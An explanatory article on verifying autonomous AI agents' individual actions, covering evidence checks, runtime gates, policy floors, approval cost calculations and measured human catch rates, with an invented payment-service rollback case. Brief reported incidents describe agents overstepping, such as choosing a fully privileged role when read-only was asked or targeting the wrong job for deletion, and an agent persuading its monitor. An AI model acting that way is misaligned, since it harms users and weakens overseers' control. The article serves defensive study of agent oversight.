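# Decision assurance for autonomous AI agents: how to verify an agent's individual operational decisions

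## What it means to verify a single decision

Decision assurance means checking individual decisions made by AI agents that can act on real systems. Before an action takes effect, the checks test whether the evidence supports it, whether the facts it depends on hold, and whether policy and authority permit it. Afterwards, a record lets someone else repeat the checks. The term has had this meaning since 2026, but engineers had already developed most of the methods as runtime enforcement, guardrails and runtime verification.

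An agent here is a language model that chooses and calls tools to carry out a task in several steps. A tool call is the agent's request to run a named function with given arguments, such as refunding 80 euros on a certain order or restarting a certain server. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from the non-profit MLCommons and several universities and firms, includes two companies' figures on the scale of their work with agents. The payments company Stripe reports that it merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes each week, after human review, and the bank BNY reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its internal platform.

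An operational decision is an agent's choice of a particular action that changes a system's state or commits an organisation's resources or attention. In *Auditable LLM Autonomy for Operational Decision-Making*, a review of research on agents in operations, Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou (2026) count escalations as operational decisions, including an alert that wakes the on-call engineer but changes no server settings. They also distinguish a decision's purpose from its action surface, meaning the systems and records that the decision can change. A mistaken diagnosis may waste some time if a person reads it, but the same text can take a service down if it triggers an automatic rollback.

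Isolating a single decision can be hard, especially when several agents delegate work to one another. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that in such cases the decision emerges from the whole chain and has no identifiable point at which to capture it. That seems right about the reasons for a decision. But if the decision is to issue a refund, for example, some agent in the chain must still make the call that issues it, and a check can be placed at that call. The check will be weaker because the grounds for the refund are scattered across the separate contexts of several agents.

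### Why a good model and a valid login are not enough

*Think Before You Act* (2026), which presents a system for intercepting tool calls, says that software often executes an agent's proposed actions without an independent check that they comply with policy or complete the task. The paper gives this as background and does not measure how often it happens. If nobody checks the action itself, an organisation has to rely on other evidence, usually that the model did well in tests and that the agent logged in with valid credentials.

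A test result is an average over tasks that somebody chose in advance. If a model handles 99 tasks out of 100 correctly and then takes 1,000 actions a day at the same rate, about ten will be wrong, and the score does not identify which ten. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can behave in unsafe or unauthorised ways even while its model, configuration, credentials, tools and operating conditions all stay the same. An action that was right yesterday can also be wrong today because the underlying system has changed.

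A login establishes which agent is calling and what authority someone has delegated to it. An agent authorized to issue refunds uses the same valid credential whether it refunds the correct order or the wrong one, so the login can't show whether the decision was correct. Hsu and colleagues therefore treat identity and reliability as separate matters, each needing its own evidence.

Researchers have begun to check agents' individual actions. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos et al., 2026), which studies agents in military staff work, describes its approach as verifying individual actions rather than the model. In that setting, whether an action complies can depend at once on where things are, what has already happened and what a message means, and testing the model before deployment does not determine any of these.

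### A new name with several meanings

Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou use "decision assurance" for the mechanisms between evidence and action that make an agent's autonomy defensible. The term is narrower than AI safety and more technical than a governance policy. They sort the mechanisms into four layers. The evidence layer restricts what the agent may treat as support for a claim, with rules about the source, its age and conflicts between sources. The verification layer tests preconditions, which are the facts about the system that must hold for the action to be safe or valid. These tests use means outside the model's own text, such as a dry run. The gating layer uses a control outside the model to allow, block or hold a tool call before it runs. The auditability layer keeps a decision trace, a linked record of the evidence, checks, tool calls and action taken.

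Much of the review's criticism is of systems that have a layer in name only. A developer may write that "the agent checks" its work when no log records what it checked or against what. An instruction in a prompt to ask for approval is not a gate if the tool can run without that approval. Where the environment cannot enforce the gate, the two authors would treat the agent as a source of recommendations, however autonomous it looks. Their scheme sorts methods, but the review does not establish how well any layer works, and they acknowledge that it is not systematic.

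Engineers of safety-critical systems may find the word "assurance" too strong here. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) reserve it for good reasons to believe that a system will show certain harmful behaviours never or very rarely, at a stated rate such as once in a million demands. A set of mechanisms does not by itself establish such a rate. The same report nevertheless gives perhaps the best argument for building the mechanisms. Developers arrive at machine-learned components by experiment and cannot understand their inner workings well enough to vouch for them, so Bloomfield and Rushby would put little trust in the component and guard it with simpler systems. They concede that some guards also need machine learning, for instance to perceive the road around a car, and those guards then need guards of their own.

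Two other uses of the vocabulary appeared in the same year. In *When Decisions Have No Assurance, AI Risks Everything*, written for the Institute for Critical Infrastructure Technology (ICIT), Harkins (2026) defines decision assurance as an organisation's ability to show with evidence that each decision, by a person or a machine, stays within set risk limits, goes through controls that work and has the intended result. The definition is his own, since ICIT is a think tank that takes no institutional positions. It covers human decisions, which the review leaves aside. It also requires the intended result, so a careful decision with an unlucky outcome would count as a failure of assurance.

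A narrower use comes from Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services across the Edge–Cloud Continuum?*, who reviewed 39 studies of language models that help to place, configure and repair services on machines ranging from local devices to data centres. They distinguish four targets of assurance:

- representation validity, for example whether a generated configuration file follows the required syntax;
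- decision validity, for example whether a proposed allocation of work respects limits on capacity and delay;
- execution safety, which covers restricted tools and approval before a privileged change;
- outcome and recovery validity, which means checking after the action that the service has reached the intended state.

"Decision validity" is one of four items here, while the review's "decision assurance" would cover most of the list and add the record. Wu and colleagues also ask whether each check is independent of the model and whether it can prevent, redirect or reverse the action. A non-binding second opinion from the same model scores poorly on both.

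The term "decision assurance" is new and not settled. A reader who searches for it will miss most of the relevant work, and two organisations that both claim to have decision assurance may mean quite different things.

### Five questions about one action

It is useful to ask what a given check can establish. For example, a customer tells an online shop that she has sent back a kettle, and the agent that handles the shop's refunds proposes to refund her 80 euros. Someone checking that proposal could ask five questions.

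1. Does the agent have the authority? The shop must have given this agent the right to issue refunds, and refunds of this size.
2. Does the evidence support the action? A scan from the carrier supports the claim that the kettle is on its way back. The customer's message only asserts it.
3. Does policy permit it? The shop may refuse all refunds after 30 days, whoever issues them.
4. Does the action stay within what was asked? Refunding the kettle does. Cancelling her other order because she sounded annoyed does not.
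5. Is it safe in the present state of the system? If a colleague issued the same refund ten minutes ago, the shop will pay twice.

Answering yes to one of these questions does not answer the others. A manager who may approve refunds of any size can still break the 30-day rule, and a refund can satisfy every written rule but rely on a scan of another parcel. Published designs group the questions differently. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) puts the check of a plan against the user's intent, policy and ethics before any observation of the world, and puts the operating conditions in a separate layer. Wu and colleagues list validating, authorising and acting as separate steps, and note that a successful validation does not imply permission to execute. A report that an agent's actions "pass verification" therefore means little unless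 the reader knows which of these questions the verification covered.

A checker can answer the questions about authority and the limits of the request only if somebody has written the answers down. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) uses the term "delegated-autonomy boundary" for decisions about what people may delegate to a system, with how much authority and oversight, and how they get control back. It argues that these decisions are requirements the organisation should settle first, but that development teams tend to bury them in prompts, tool descriptions and runtime policies. If an agent's refund limit appears only in its prompt, a checker outside the model has nothing to compare a refund call with.

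A decision can pass all five questions and still turn out badly. Suppose the carrier's scan is genuine, the refund is within the agent's limit and inside 30 days, the customer asked for exactly this, and nobody has paid her yet. The shop pays, and two days later the warehouse opens the parcel and finds a brick. The shop has lost 80 euros, even though the decision was sound on the evidence available. Now suppose the agent paid on the basis of the message without looking for a scan, and the kettle arrived the next morning in perfect condition. This decision turned out well but failed the question about evidence, and an agent that keeps deciding this way will eventually refund a customer who never sent the kettle back.

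Results are hard to interpret in operations generally. Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou warn that an improvement after an action does not show that the action caused it, and that a deterioration does not automatically establish fault, because other changes, shifting workloads and seasonal patterns affect the same measurements. They still want outcomes recorded, since a process that nobody compares with its effects may be worthless. The brick is little reason to fault that one refund, but after a run of bricks the shop would learn that a carrier's scan is weaker evidence than it had assumed.

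### Verifying the choice and not its effects

Judging a choice apart from its consequences predates language-model agents. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2018, first circulated in 2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues studied rescue robots, satellites and cars in which one program makes the high-level choices and a conventional control system carries them out. They call the deciding program a rational agent because it holds explicit beliefs and goals and acts on them.

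The usual safety property for such a machine is □¬bad, where □ means "at all future moments" and ¬ means "not". It means that nothing bad ever happens. Proving it requires a model of the physical world, and people tend to overlook the assumptions in that model. Dennis and colleagues therefore prove □B¬bad, where B means "the agent believes". They describe this as the agent never believing that something bad happens, but the formula requires the agent to always believe that nothing bad is happening. An agent with no information either way fits their description but fails the formula. The stricter requirement is better for decisions made on patchy evidence.

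In their cruise-control example, the agent can receive four beliefs from outside: that the gap to the car ahead is safe, that the car is at the speed limit, that the driver is accelerating, and that the driver is braking. A model checker, a program that works through every possible run of another program, tested the agent against all combinations of these beliefs, even the one in which the driver brakes and accelerates at once. It proved □(A accelerate → B safe), where A marks an action and B a belief. This means that whenever the agent accelerates, it believes that it is a safe distance from the car in front. The proof assumes that another component calculates "safe" correctly, so the theorem would still hold if the distance sensor misread and the car hit the one ahead.

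Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They argue that nobody can verify an autonomous system together with its whole environment, and that a guarantee about the system's choices, with explicit assumptions, is more valuable than a guarantee about the world whose assumptions are hidden in a model.

The method requires beliefs to be stored as data. Programmers write these agents in languages that keep beliefs, goals and intentions in explicit structures, and the model checker reads the belief structure to decide whether "B safe" holds. A language model has no such structure. Any beliefs it has are spread across a great many numerical values, which no checker can reliably translate into a list of propositions. The agent can write "the parcel has arrived" before it issues a refund, but that sentence is further output from the same process and may have little to do with what produced the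 tool call. The method also requires a list of possible inputs that a program can work through. Four beliefs, each present or absent, give sixteen combinations, but no such list exists for an agent that reads emails and server logs.

A substitute is to examine the information the agent had when it made the decision. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), on AI controllers for communication networks, proposes that the assurance layer should capture the context of a decision (the observed system state, input data and operating conditions at the time) instead of reconstructing what the model assumed internally. The earlier rule can then be restated in terms of evidence instead of belief: no refund unless a scan is on file. Dennis and colleagues could prove their property once, before the car was deployed, but a context-based check has to run again for every decision. The captured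 context also shows only that the information was available to the agent, not that the agent used it.

### Decision checks among other kinds of assurance

Organisations that deploy agents already test models and manage risk across the whole institution. Hsu and colleagues classify kinds of assurance by the question each addresses and what it examines.

| Layer | Question | What it examines | When |
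|---|---|---|---|
| Model and product evaluation | Is this model or product capable and well behaved on defined tasks? | A model or product | Before release and at version changes |
| Institutional risk governance | Does the institution manage AI risk through sound processes? | The enterprise | Periodically |
| Deployment disclosure and assurance | What may this deployment do, how autonomously, where and within what limits, and how good is the evidence? | One deployed agent with its tools and credentials | At a point in time, until a material change |
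| Identity and authority | Which agent is this, and on whose authority does it act? | A running agent and its credentials | Each session or interaction |
| Runtime control | Should this action proceed now? | A single action | In real time |

Checks on single decisions belong mostly in the last row. For the middle row, Hsu and colleagues' draft proposes the Agent Reliability Profile, a testable statement of the conditions under which a particular deployment stays within its limits. Their example is a bank's agent for handling problem payments. The vendor's evaluation shows that the product reconciles accounts well. The bank's governance process rules out any autonomous movement of funds, and the Profile lists that action as prohibited for this deployment. The credential identifies the deployment to the payments platform. When the agent tries to move money, the runtime control blocks the call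 and logs the attempt.

The example is hypothetical, and the draft reports no trial of the scheme. Still, the example shows how much a runtime check depends on earlier decisions. The check can block the transfer because the bank had already decided that this agent must not move funds. If the bank had not decided this, no amount of care at runtime could make up for it.

Runtime control, as the draft describes it, also leaves some of the five questions unanswered. Hsu and colleagues cite Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, a reference model that the Monetary Authority of Singapore published with industry partners in July 2026. They say it checks an agent's identity, delegated authority, institutional controls and risk thresholds before an action executes, and keeps a tamper-evident log. That covers authority and policy well, but they mention no test of whether the evidence supports the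 action. The evidence layer of Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou would help there.

### The rollback case

The following case is invented, though it resembles a short rollback example in Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou. An online shop's operations agent looks after its payment service. Version 41 of the service goes live at 13:58, and checkout slows at 14:02. At 14:06 the agent proposes to roll the service back to version 40, the previous version.

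Version 41 also changed the database schema, the layout of the database's records. This change appears in the change record, where the shop logs what each release altered, but not in the agent's runbook, a written procedure for dealing with incidents.

Judged by the runbook alone, the proposal looks routine. The slowdown began four minutes after a release, and rolling back to the last working version is a common remedy. But the timing would fit a sudden rush of customers or a fault at an outside supplier just as well, so it at most suggests that the release caused the slowdown. The facts so far also don't establish whether this agent may change the payment service, whether the shop's policy allows a rollback without approval, or whether anyone asked the agent to fix the problem rather than only diagnose it.

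The remaining question is whether the rollback is safe in the present state, which depends on the schema. Version 40 was written for the old schema, and if it cannot work with the new one, the rollback could turn a slow checkout into a broken one. Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou would have the agent treat the runbook as guidance and give more weight to the record of changes, which is usually more accurate about what is running. But that record shows only that the schema changed, so somebody still has to find out whether version 40 can use the new one.

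## How much checking a decision needs, and when a person must approve it

An organisation has to choose how much checking each kind of agent decision gets, and the choice depends mainly on how likely the decision is to be wrong and what happens if it is. Putting every decision through every available check and then asking a person to approve it would be slow and expensive. It might also be less safe than it sounds, because people who approve hundreds of requests a day tend to stop reading them.

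### What a decision is for and what it can change

Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou sort operational decisions into five types by intent, meaning what the decision is for. Diagnosis means working out what is happening and why. Prioritisation means allocating attention, for instance by ranking incidents. Prescription means proposing an action, and execution means carrying one out through a tool. Governance covers decisions about other decisions, such as who must approve a change, when it may go ahead and who gets access.

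Risk depends at least as much on the action surface as on the intent, so diagnosis is not always safe. The invented examples in this table keep the intent fixed and change only the action surface.

| Intent | A mistake is cheap | A mistake is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | A note on a ticket that an engineer will read | A verdict that automatically cuts a server off from the network |
| Prioritisation | The order of feature requests | The order of security alerts, when staff only read the top ten |
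| Prescription | Advice to a colleague who will test it first | A command that another program runs without review |
| Execution | Adding a label to a ticket | Deleting rows from the customer database |
| Governance | Suggesting a slot for routine maintenance | Raising the agent's own refund limit |

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Uploading code to a team's private repository is routine, but uploading the same code to a public repository leaks it. The permission check now determines whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the upload runs.

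People tend to underrate prioritisation because it changes no system directly. Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou point out that an agent that repeatedly ranks one class of incident as unimportant can lead a whole team to accept a degraded service. They also warn that one agent often moves through several intents without a visible boundary, so an overconfident diagnosis becomes a proposed fix and then an executed one. A gate at the tool call intercepts the execution step whatever the agent's intent.

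Their scheme describes risk along three dimensions. Reversibility is whether someone can undo the decision with predictable effort and limited side effects. A decision with a written rollback procedure may still be hard to reverse, because the rollback may cause failures elsewhere or need downtime. Blast radius is how far the effects of a bad change can spread, across teams and over time as well as across machines. The change can hit several departments that depend on the same platform, or leave a weakness that nobody notices for months. Agents tend to widen the blast radius because they act quickly and often use shared tools with broad privileges. Time sensitivity is how soon a wrong decision does serious harm and how long there is to check it. Under time pressure, the two authors would still check the decision, but they would use quicker checks, apply the change in stages and have a way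 to undo it ready.

The agent should not rate its own action on these dimensions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists "honest mistakes" among the reasons for dangerous actions, and its examples are mistakes about blast radius, where the agent takes a shared resource for a test copy or somebody else's branch of the code for its own. An agent that has made this mistake will also rate the action as harmless. It is safer for the owners of a tool or system to rate it in advance. Claude Code does something like this in its automatic mode. Reading and searching files need no further check, and neither do edits inside the project folder, since the user can review them through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to a model judge for a stricter check.

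### A rule for allowing, asking or blocking

A rough calculation turns these dimensions into a choice. Let p be the probability that a proposed action is wrong, and L the loss if a wrong action runs. L is larger when the blast radius is wide and when the action is hard to reverse. Let R be the cost of having a person review the action, c the reviewer's catch rate (the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops) and B the value of the action if it is correct. Compared with an ideal in which every correct action runs and no wrong one does, the average costs are:

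- allow: pL, the expected loss from wrong actions;
- ask: R + (1 − c)pL, the review plus the loss from wrong actions that the reviewer misses;
- block: (1 − p)B, the value of the correct actions that never happen.

Suppose an agent proposes a configuration change to a payment service. Say p is 2%, L is 50,000 euros, c is 70% and R is 40 euros, which buys half an hour from an engineer who costs 80 euros an hour. Allowing the change costs 0.02 × 50,000 = 1,000 euros on average. Asking costs 40 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 340 euros, and blocking costs 0.98B. The organisation should therefore ask, unless B is under about 347 euros, in which case it should block the change.

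Suppose instead that the agent wants to label a support ticket, and a wrong label wastes 5 euros of somebody's time. With the other figures unchanged, allowing the action costs 10 cents and asking a person costs 40.03 euros. Even a much quicker review wouldn't be worthwhile, because a perfect reviewer could save only those 10 cents. Blocking is better than allowing only if a correct label is worth less than about 10 cents, and then the shop would have little reason to use an agent to label tickets.

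In general, asking costs less than allowing when cpL is greater than R, which means when p is above R/(cL). For the payment change, that threshold is about 0.11%, or one error in 875. The error rate p is usually the least certain of these numbers, and nobody knows it to within a percentage point for a new agent on a new kind of action. But the organisation only has to judge whether the agent gets such changes wrong more often than once in 875, and it would be rash to assume that most agents today do better than that.

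The rule leaves out the cost of waiting. If checkout is failing, ten minutes in an approval queue may lose more money than the review saves. The rule also ignores the correct actions that reviewers reject. If they wrongly reject 10% of them and B is 2,000 euros, asking costs another 196 euros on average. Averages are a poor guide when L is large enough to close the business, even if the chance of losing it is only 2%. The rule also treats each decision separately, although a run of small actions can add up to a large one. Most importantly, it assumes that c is fixed, while the measurements further on suggest that c falls as the number of requests rises.

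### From the rule to a gate

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime, the program that runs an agent and its tools. Its gate uses a decision function that takes the tool, the arguments, the current state and the active policy, and returns ALLOW, PROMPT or DENY.

The function applies its rules in a fixed order. It denies anything on a built-in list of unsafe actions, then anything that changes state while the agent is in read-only mode, then anything the current run's restrictions forbid. After that, the first matching rule from the host (the application that contains the agent) decides. If none matches, the first matching rule of the agent's permission mode decides. If no rule matches there either, the gate prompts for confirmation if the tool's own setting requires it and otherwise allows the call.

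The procedure applies a run's restrictions before the host's rules, so a broad permission in the host's settings can't cancel them. The final step is weaker because a call that no rule covers goes straight through if whoever registered the tool forgot to mark it as needing confirmation. Jin and colleagues nonetheless describe the procedure as failing closed, meaning that it refuses when authority is unclear.

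Their support-desk example shows how to separate low-risk steps from riskier ones. The agent may freely look up the customer, search the help pages and draft a reply, but sending the reply is a separate tool with its own rule. That rule allows sending only if the confidence value in the call is at least 0.9. The model supplies that value as one of the call's arguments, so the agent is in effect estimating p itself. The rule also doesn't depend on L, so a reply that promises a refund needs the same 0.9 as one that confirms opening hours.

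A request for approval also needs someone to answer it. In another example from Jin and colleagues, a scheduler starts the agent with no user present, so the host must set the permissions in advance, and the only options are to allow or block. If the agent is denied permission, the run ends with a visible error. The paper reports no quantitative evaluation, so it shows how such a gate can work but not how often it decides correctly.

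There are more options than these three. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a design in which one component, the reasoning plane, decides about each step and four others enforce the decision on the network, identities, machines and data. The reasoning plane can interrupt the agent in six ways:

- pause: hold the action until some condition resolves, such as a fresh check of the agent's delegated authority;
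- escalate: send the decision to a person or another higher authority and wait for the answer;
- narrow: let the action go ahead with fewer permissions than the agent normally has;
- modify: rewrite the action, for instance by replacing a customer's raw identifier with a token;
- defer: wait for a condition such as a security check on the machine, with a deadline after which the system decides again;
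- rollback: return to an earlier checkpoint and compensate for what has already happened.

Pause and defer are hard to tell apart. Tallam also calls allow and deny special cases of the six, though neither is on the list. Tallam's useful idea is that a gate can change a decision before anyone has to accept or refuse it. Deferring lets more information arrive, which can lower p. Narrowing and modifying can lower L. Suppose the payment change first goes to one customer in twenty and the possible loss shrinks in proportion. L is then 2,500 euros, allowing costs 50 euros and asking costs 55, so the agent can make the small change alone. The decision to extend it to everyone can wait until there are some results.

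Tallam also identifies seven points in an agent's cycle where a system could intervene, from forming a plan, through choosing a tool and filling in its arguments, to committing the action and sealing the record. The commit is the last point where the system can block an action before it has effects that need repair. A check on the plan comes earlier and covers the whole sequence of steps, but most current agent software has no obvious place to attach one. Approving the plan also does not cover everything that follows, because an agent allowed to use the refund tool can still enter the wrong amount. Tallam tested the core of the policy engine but leaves testing the full system with a live agent to future work.

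### Minimums that the agent cannot go below

For some decisions, the law or an organisation's own policy may require a person's approval whatever the agent's error rate. *Governed Agentic Process Automation* (Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti, 2026) builds this in as a policy floor, a minimum level of scrutiny that the agent can raise but not lower.

Their case is the onboarding of new staff at a contact-centre company. For each new colleague a language model chooses one of three routes, in increasing order of caution: standard, enhanced, or human approval required. A separate program computes the floor from the person's record. High data access combined with a managerial post or contractor status requires human approval. High access or contractor status alone requires at least the enhanced route, and everyone else may take the standard one. The system then executes

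g(e) = max(π(e), r(e)),

where e is the case, π(e) the model's proposal, r(e) the floor, and max picks the more cautious of the two. If the model's output is malformed, the system uses a route computed from the same policy. Where several rules apply, the strictest sets the floor.

The test used 166 synthetic staff profiles, which the company judged realistic, and 43 of them required human approval. Without the floor, the model Qwen2.5 sent none of the 43 to a person and chose the enhanced route for all of them, one step below what the policy required. It was still 74% accurate on whether a case needed approval, because most didn't, and that figure might have looked tolerable in a summary. A second model, llama3.1, sent all 43 to a person but also sent 10 other profiles for approval unnecessarily. With the floor on, all of Qwen2.5's cases were routed correctly. Pacella and colleagues acknowledge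 that this result follows from the construction and is not evidence of the model's judgement.

The result for Qwen2.5 alone is less alarming than it looks, because the researchers never showed either model the policy, so it had to guess where the threshold lay. The paper concludes that organisations shouldn't rely on prompts for such rules. That is probably right, but the experiment didn't test a model with the rules in its prompt. It is also unclear what the model contributed, since in one run the floor overrode Qwen2.5's proposal in 143 of 166 cases, and the plain rule-based program got every case right without a model. A floor seems most useful when the model is needed to raise some decisions above it, for example by spotting an odd case that the rules don't mention. A floor can't reduce needless escalation, because it only moves decisions upwards.

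### Authority that changes over time

The 2% in the payment example is a guess, and even a good estimate goes out of date. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes to tie an agent's authority to the current evidence for trusting it. Whoever delegates the work sets a ceiling on that authority, and below the ceiling, the agent's authority at any moment depends on evidence that is both valid and applicable. A genuine, recent test report on a trading agent is valid, but it does not apply in a crash if the tests covered only calm markets. The system would then move the agent from trading alone to taking smaller positions, needing human approval or only making recommendations, even though nobody has changed the agent or the policy. Once there is applicable evidence again, the agent can regain authority up to the ceiling.

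Each change of authority advances a counter called the authority epoch. An order authorized in epoch 41 may still be queued when new evidence lowers the trading limit and epoch 42 begins. The gate in front of the broker then rejects the order, and the agent has to request authorization again. The paper's tests, which use scripted scenarios and a simulated broker in a single domain, provide some evidence that the mechanism runs as designed. It is much harder to determine whether a real organisation could list which evidence supports which permission and keep that list current.

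Zagarella (2026), in *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*, instead proposes basing the amount of checking on the agent's record. Actions with outside effects get one of three levels of oversight: the agent acts alone, the agent drafts and a person confirms, or the action stays blocked until a person authorizes it. When a check fails, that class of action immediately moves up one level. It moves down again only after the pass rate has stayed above a threshold for several consecutive evaluation cycles. Oversight tightens faster than it relaxes because, Zagarella argues, a missed safety problem is usually far worse than some extra checking.

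The principle is reasonable, but the details need work. One passage requires moving an agent to a stricter level of checking after a single failure, while another requires this only when the pass rate drops below a lower threshold. An agent that takes 100 actions of one class a day and gets 2% of them wrong will get through only about 13% of days without an error. If the checks find the errors, the single-failure rule would soon put this agent on the strictest level and probably keep it there. The proposal also doesn't explain how to compute the risk of an action, which is the hardest part.

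Zagarella's text is an Internet-Draft, a working document in the format of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Zagarella wrote it alone and offered it as input to a proposed working group. It expires on 25 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Its intended status is informational, so it would not become a standard even if the IETF published it. A supplier who relies on this draft to claim that it follows "the IETF approach" is overstating the draft's standing.

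### What a person needs in order to approve

All these schemes send some decisions to a person, and the rule is based on that person catching 70% of the bad ones. Nobody could catch that many from a prompt that shows only "Run cleanup script?" and two buttons.

The incidents Anthropic has reported suggest what a reviewer needs to see before approving an action. In one, from Anthropic's engineering post, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The reviewer needs to see which job that is and who owns it. In another, from the company's later article, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The role's name might not have revealed this, so the reviewer needs a list of what the role permits. If the agent asks to run a script it has written, the reviewer needs to see the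 script's contents.

A usable request would therefore include the exact call with its final arguments, the system or record it will affect, what the user originally asked for, and whether anyone can undo the action. It should also give the evidence with its source and time, and say which automatic checks passed, failed or never ran. Checks that never ran are easy to leave out, but a reviewer who sees only two passed checks may assume there were only two to make. It also helps if the reviewer can do more than accept or refuse. In Tallam's design, the person may answer an escalation with any of the six interruptions, for instance by approving the change for a smaller group of customers.

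It is less clear whether the reviewer should read the agent's own explanation. Anthropic removes the agent's prose and the tools' output before its model judge sees a request, so that the agent can't talk the judge into a bad decision. In its tests, the judge did worse on overeager actions when this material was included. People may react differently, but a fluent justification at the top of a request can still lead a reviewer to check whether the story makes sense instead of whether it is true. As a precaution, it seems sensible to put the facts from the system first and the agent's reasons below them, clearly labeled.

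The approver also has to be separate from the proposer. Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou say no single agent identity should propose, approve and execute a privileged action. Approval must therefore arrive through a channel the agent can't write to. The agent must also be unable to edit its own permissions, and Claude Code's default rules forbid such edits. With coding agents, the separation is usually weaker on the human side, because the developer who approves the command also wants the task finished. For a high-stakes change, it would be better to ask someone whose deadline doesn't depend on the answer.

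People can also review only so many requests. If agents send 600 requests a day and each takes two minutes to review, that is 20 hours of work, or full-time work for two and a half people. At half an hour each, the kind of review that cost 40 euros in the payment example, they would take 300 hours. If the organisation lets low-stakes actions run without approval and sends only ten requests a day to a person, careful reviews take five hours. Requests can also arrive in peaks that daily totals don't show. An outage produces many urgent requests at once, when the people who could judge them are busiest, and the waiting time adds to the damage.

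### How often people approve, and what they catch

Anthropic has published measurements from Claude Code, which used to require approval by default before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to the company's engineering post, and 97% according to its August 2026 article. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval.

High approval rates don't prove that reviewers are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of the actions of an agent that gets 2% wrong. Anthropic interprets the figure for plans as showing that people read plans more carefully, but a plan is an early draft, and users may send it back because they have changed their minds. To measure whether reviewers catch errors, evaluators need to know which requests were wrong.

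Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

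These catch rates change the payment example a good deal. In the table, a review still costs 40 euros and allowing the change still costs 1,000 euros.

| Catch rate | Where the figure comes from | Cost of asking | Saving over allowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Assumed above | 340 | 660 |
| 17% | Testers early in a session | 870 | 130 |
| 13.6% | All testers | 904 | 96 |
| 5% | Testers after 50 or more prompts | 990 | 10 |

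Someone who clicks through a prompt spends seconds on it instead of half an hour, so the real review would be cheaper than this, but almost all of the expected loss would remain. With a catch rate of 13.6%, blocking becomes the better choice for any change worth less than about 922 euros, up from the earlier threshold of 347. If the repeated prompts cause the decline from 17% to 5%, 50 needless prompts add 120 euros to the expected cost of the next important decision. A calculation that treats each ticket label separately leaves out this added cost.

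Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it used the study to argue for replacing most prompts with a model judge. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, and people may take more care with a system they will have to repair themselves. On the other hand, the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, and a mistake such as a refund to the wrong customer is harder to spot.

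### When approval is worth having

Claude Code usage also supports the argument that approval becomes routine, because many users have arranged to skip the prompts. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had by June 2026 written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. It puts the share who allow every shell command at 5%, and says another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. This may be reasonable on a throwaway copy of a project, where L may be close to zero and the prompts are only a nuisance. But a rule written for convenience in one project may still be there when the agent gets access to something valuable.

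Routine approval also misleads everyone else. A log entry marked "approved by J. Smith" looks like a second opinion, and after an accident people may blame J. Smith, who had two seconds to check that request and 80 others to check that morning. An organisation that counts such approvals as a safeguard may give the agent more power than it would without an approval step.

However, the measured catch rates come from a stream of prompts about individual commands, so they do not measure how well an engineer does with one prepared request and half an hour to study it. Anthropic still recommends careful human review of high-stakes changes to production systems, and says in its engineering post that the model judge does not replace it. Even a poor reviewer can be worth paying for when the loss is large enough. If L were 5 million euros instead of 50,000, a catch rate of 5% would save 5,000 euros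 for a 40-euro review.

People also know things that no system records. An engineer may remember that a colleague is moving the database this afternoon, or that the customer is in a legal dispute with the company. The paper on assurance-conditioned authorization points out that trusted employees sometimes hold back from an action they are permitted to take, because the circumstances are unusual or they would have to answer for the result. Software agents don't face those consequences, and an organisation can't assume they will show the same restraint.

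On this evidence, requiring approval for every action is a poor default. Requiring it for a few high-stakes decisions is much easier to defend, provided that the organisation measures how often its reviewers catch bad requests. It can copy Anthropic's method and occasionally add a request to the queue that should be rejected but does nothing if approved. With ten real requests a day and one planted request a week, it would take a long time to measure the catch rate precisely, but the organisation would learn fairly soon whether the rate is nearer 70% or 5%. Reviewers who know that some requests are fake may also read the real ones more carefully.

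### The rollback request

In the rollback case, the agent proposes returning the payment service, which every customer uses, to version 40. This is an execution decision, and the shop's floor for any rollback of this service is approval by the on-call engineer, who did not give the agent its task. At 14:07 the gate holds the call and sends her the request. If the request contains only the agent's summary, she will see a slow checkout, a recent release and a standard remedy, and she will probably approve the rollback. The request must therefore include the change record for version 41, with the schema change clearly shown. Checkout is still slow while she reads, so the request also has a deadline. If she hasn't answered by 14:12, the gate calls a second engineer and continues to hold the rollback.

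## Checking the evidence behind a decision

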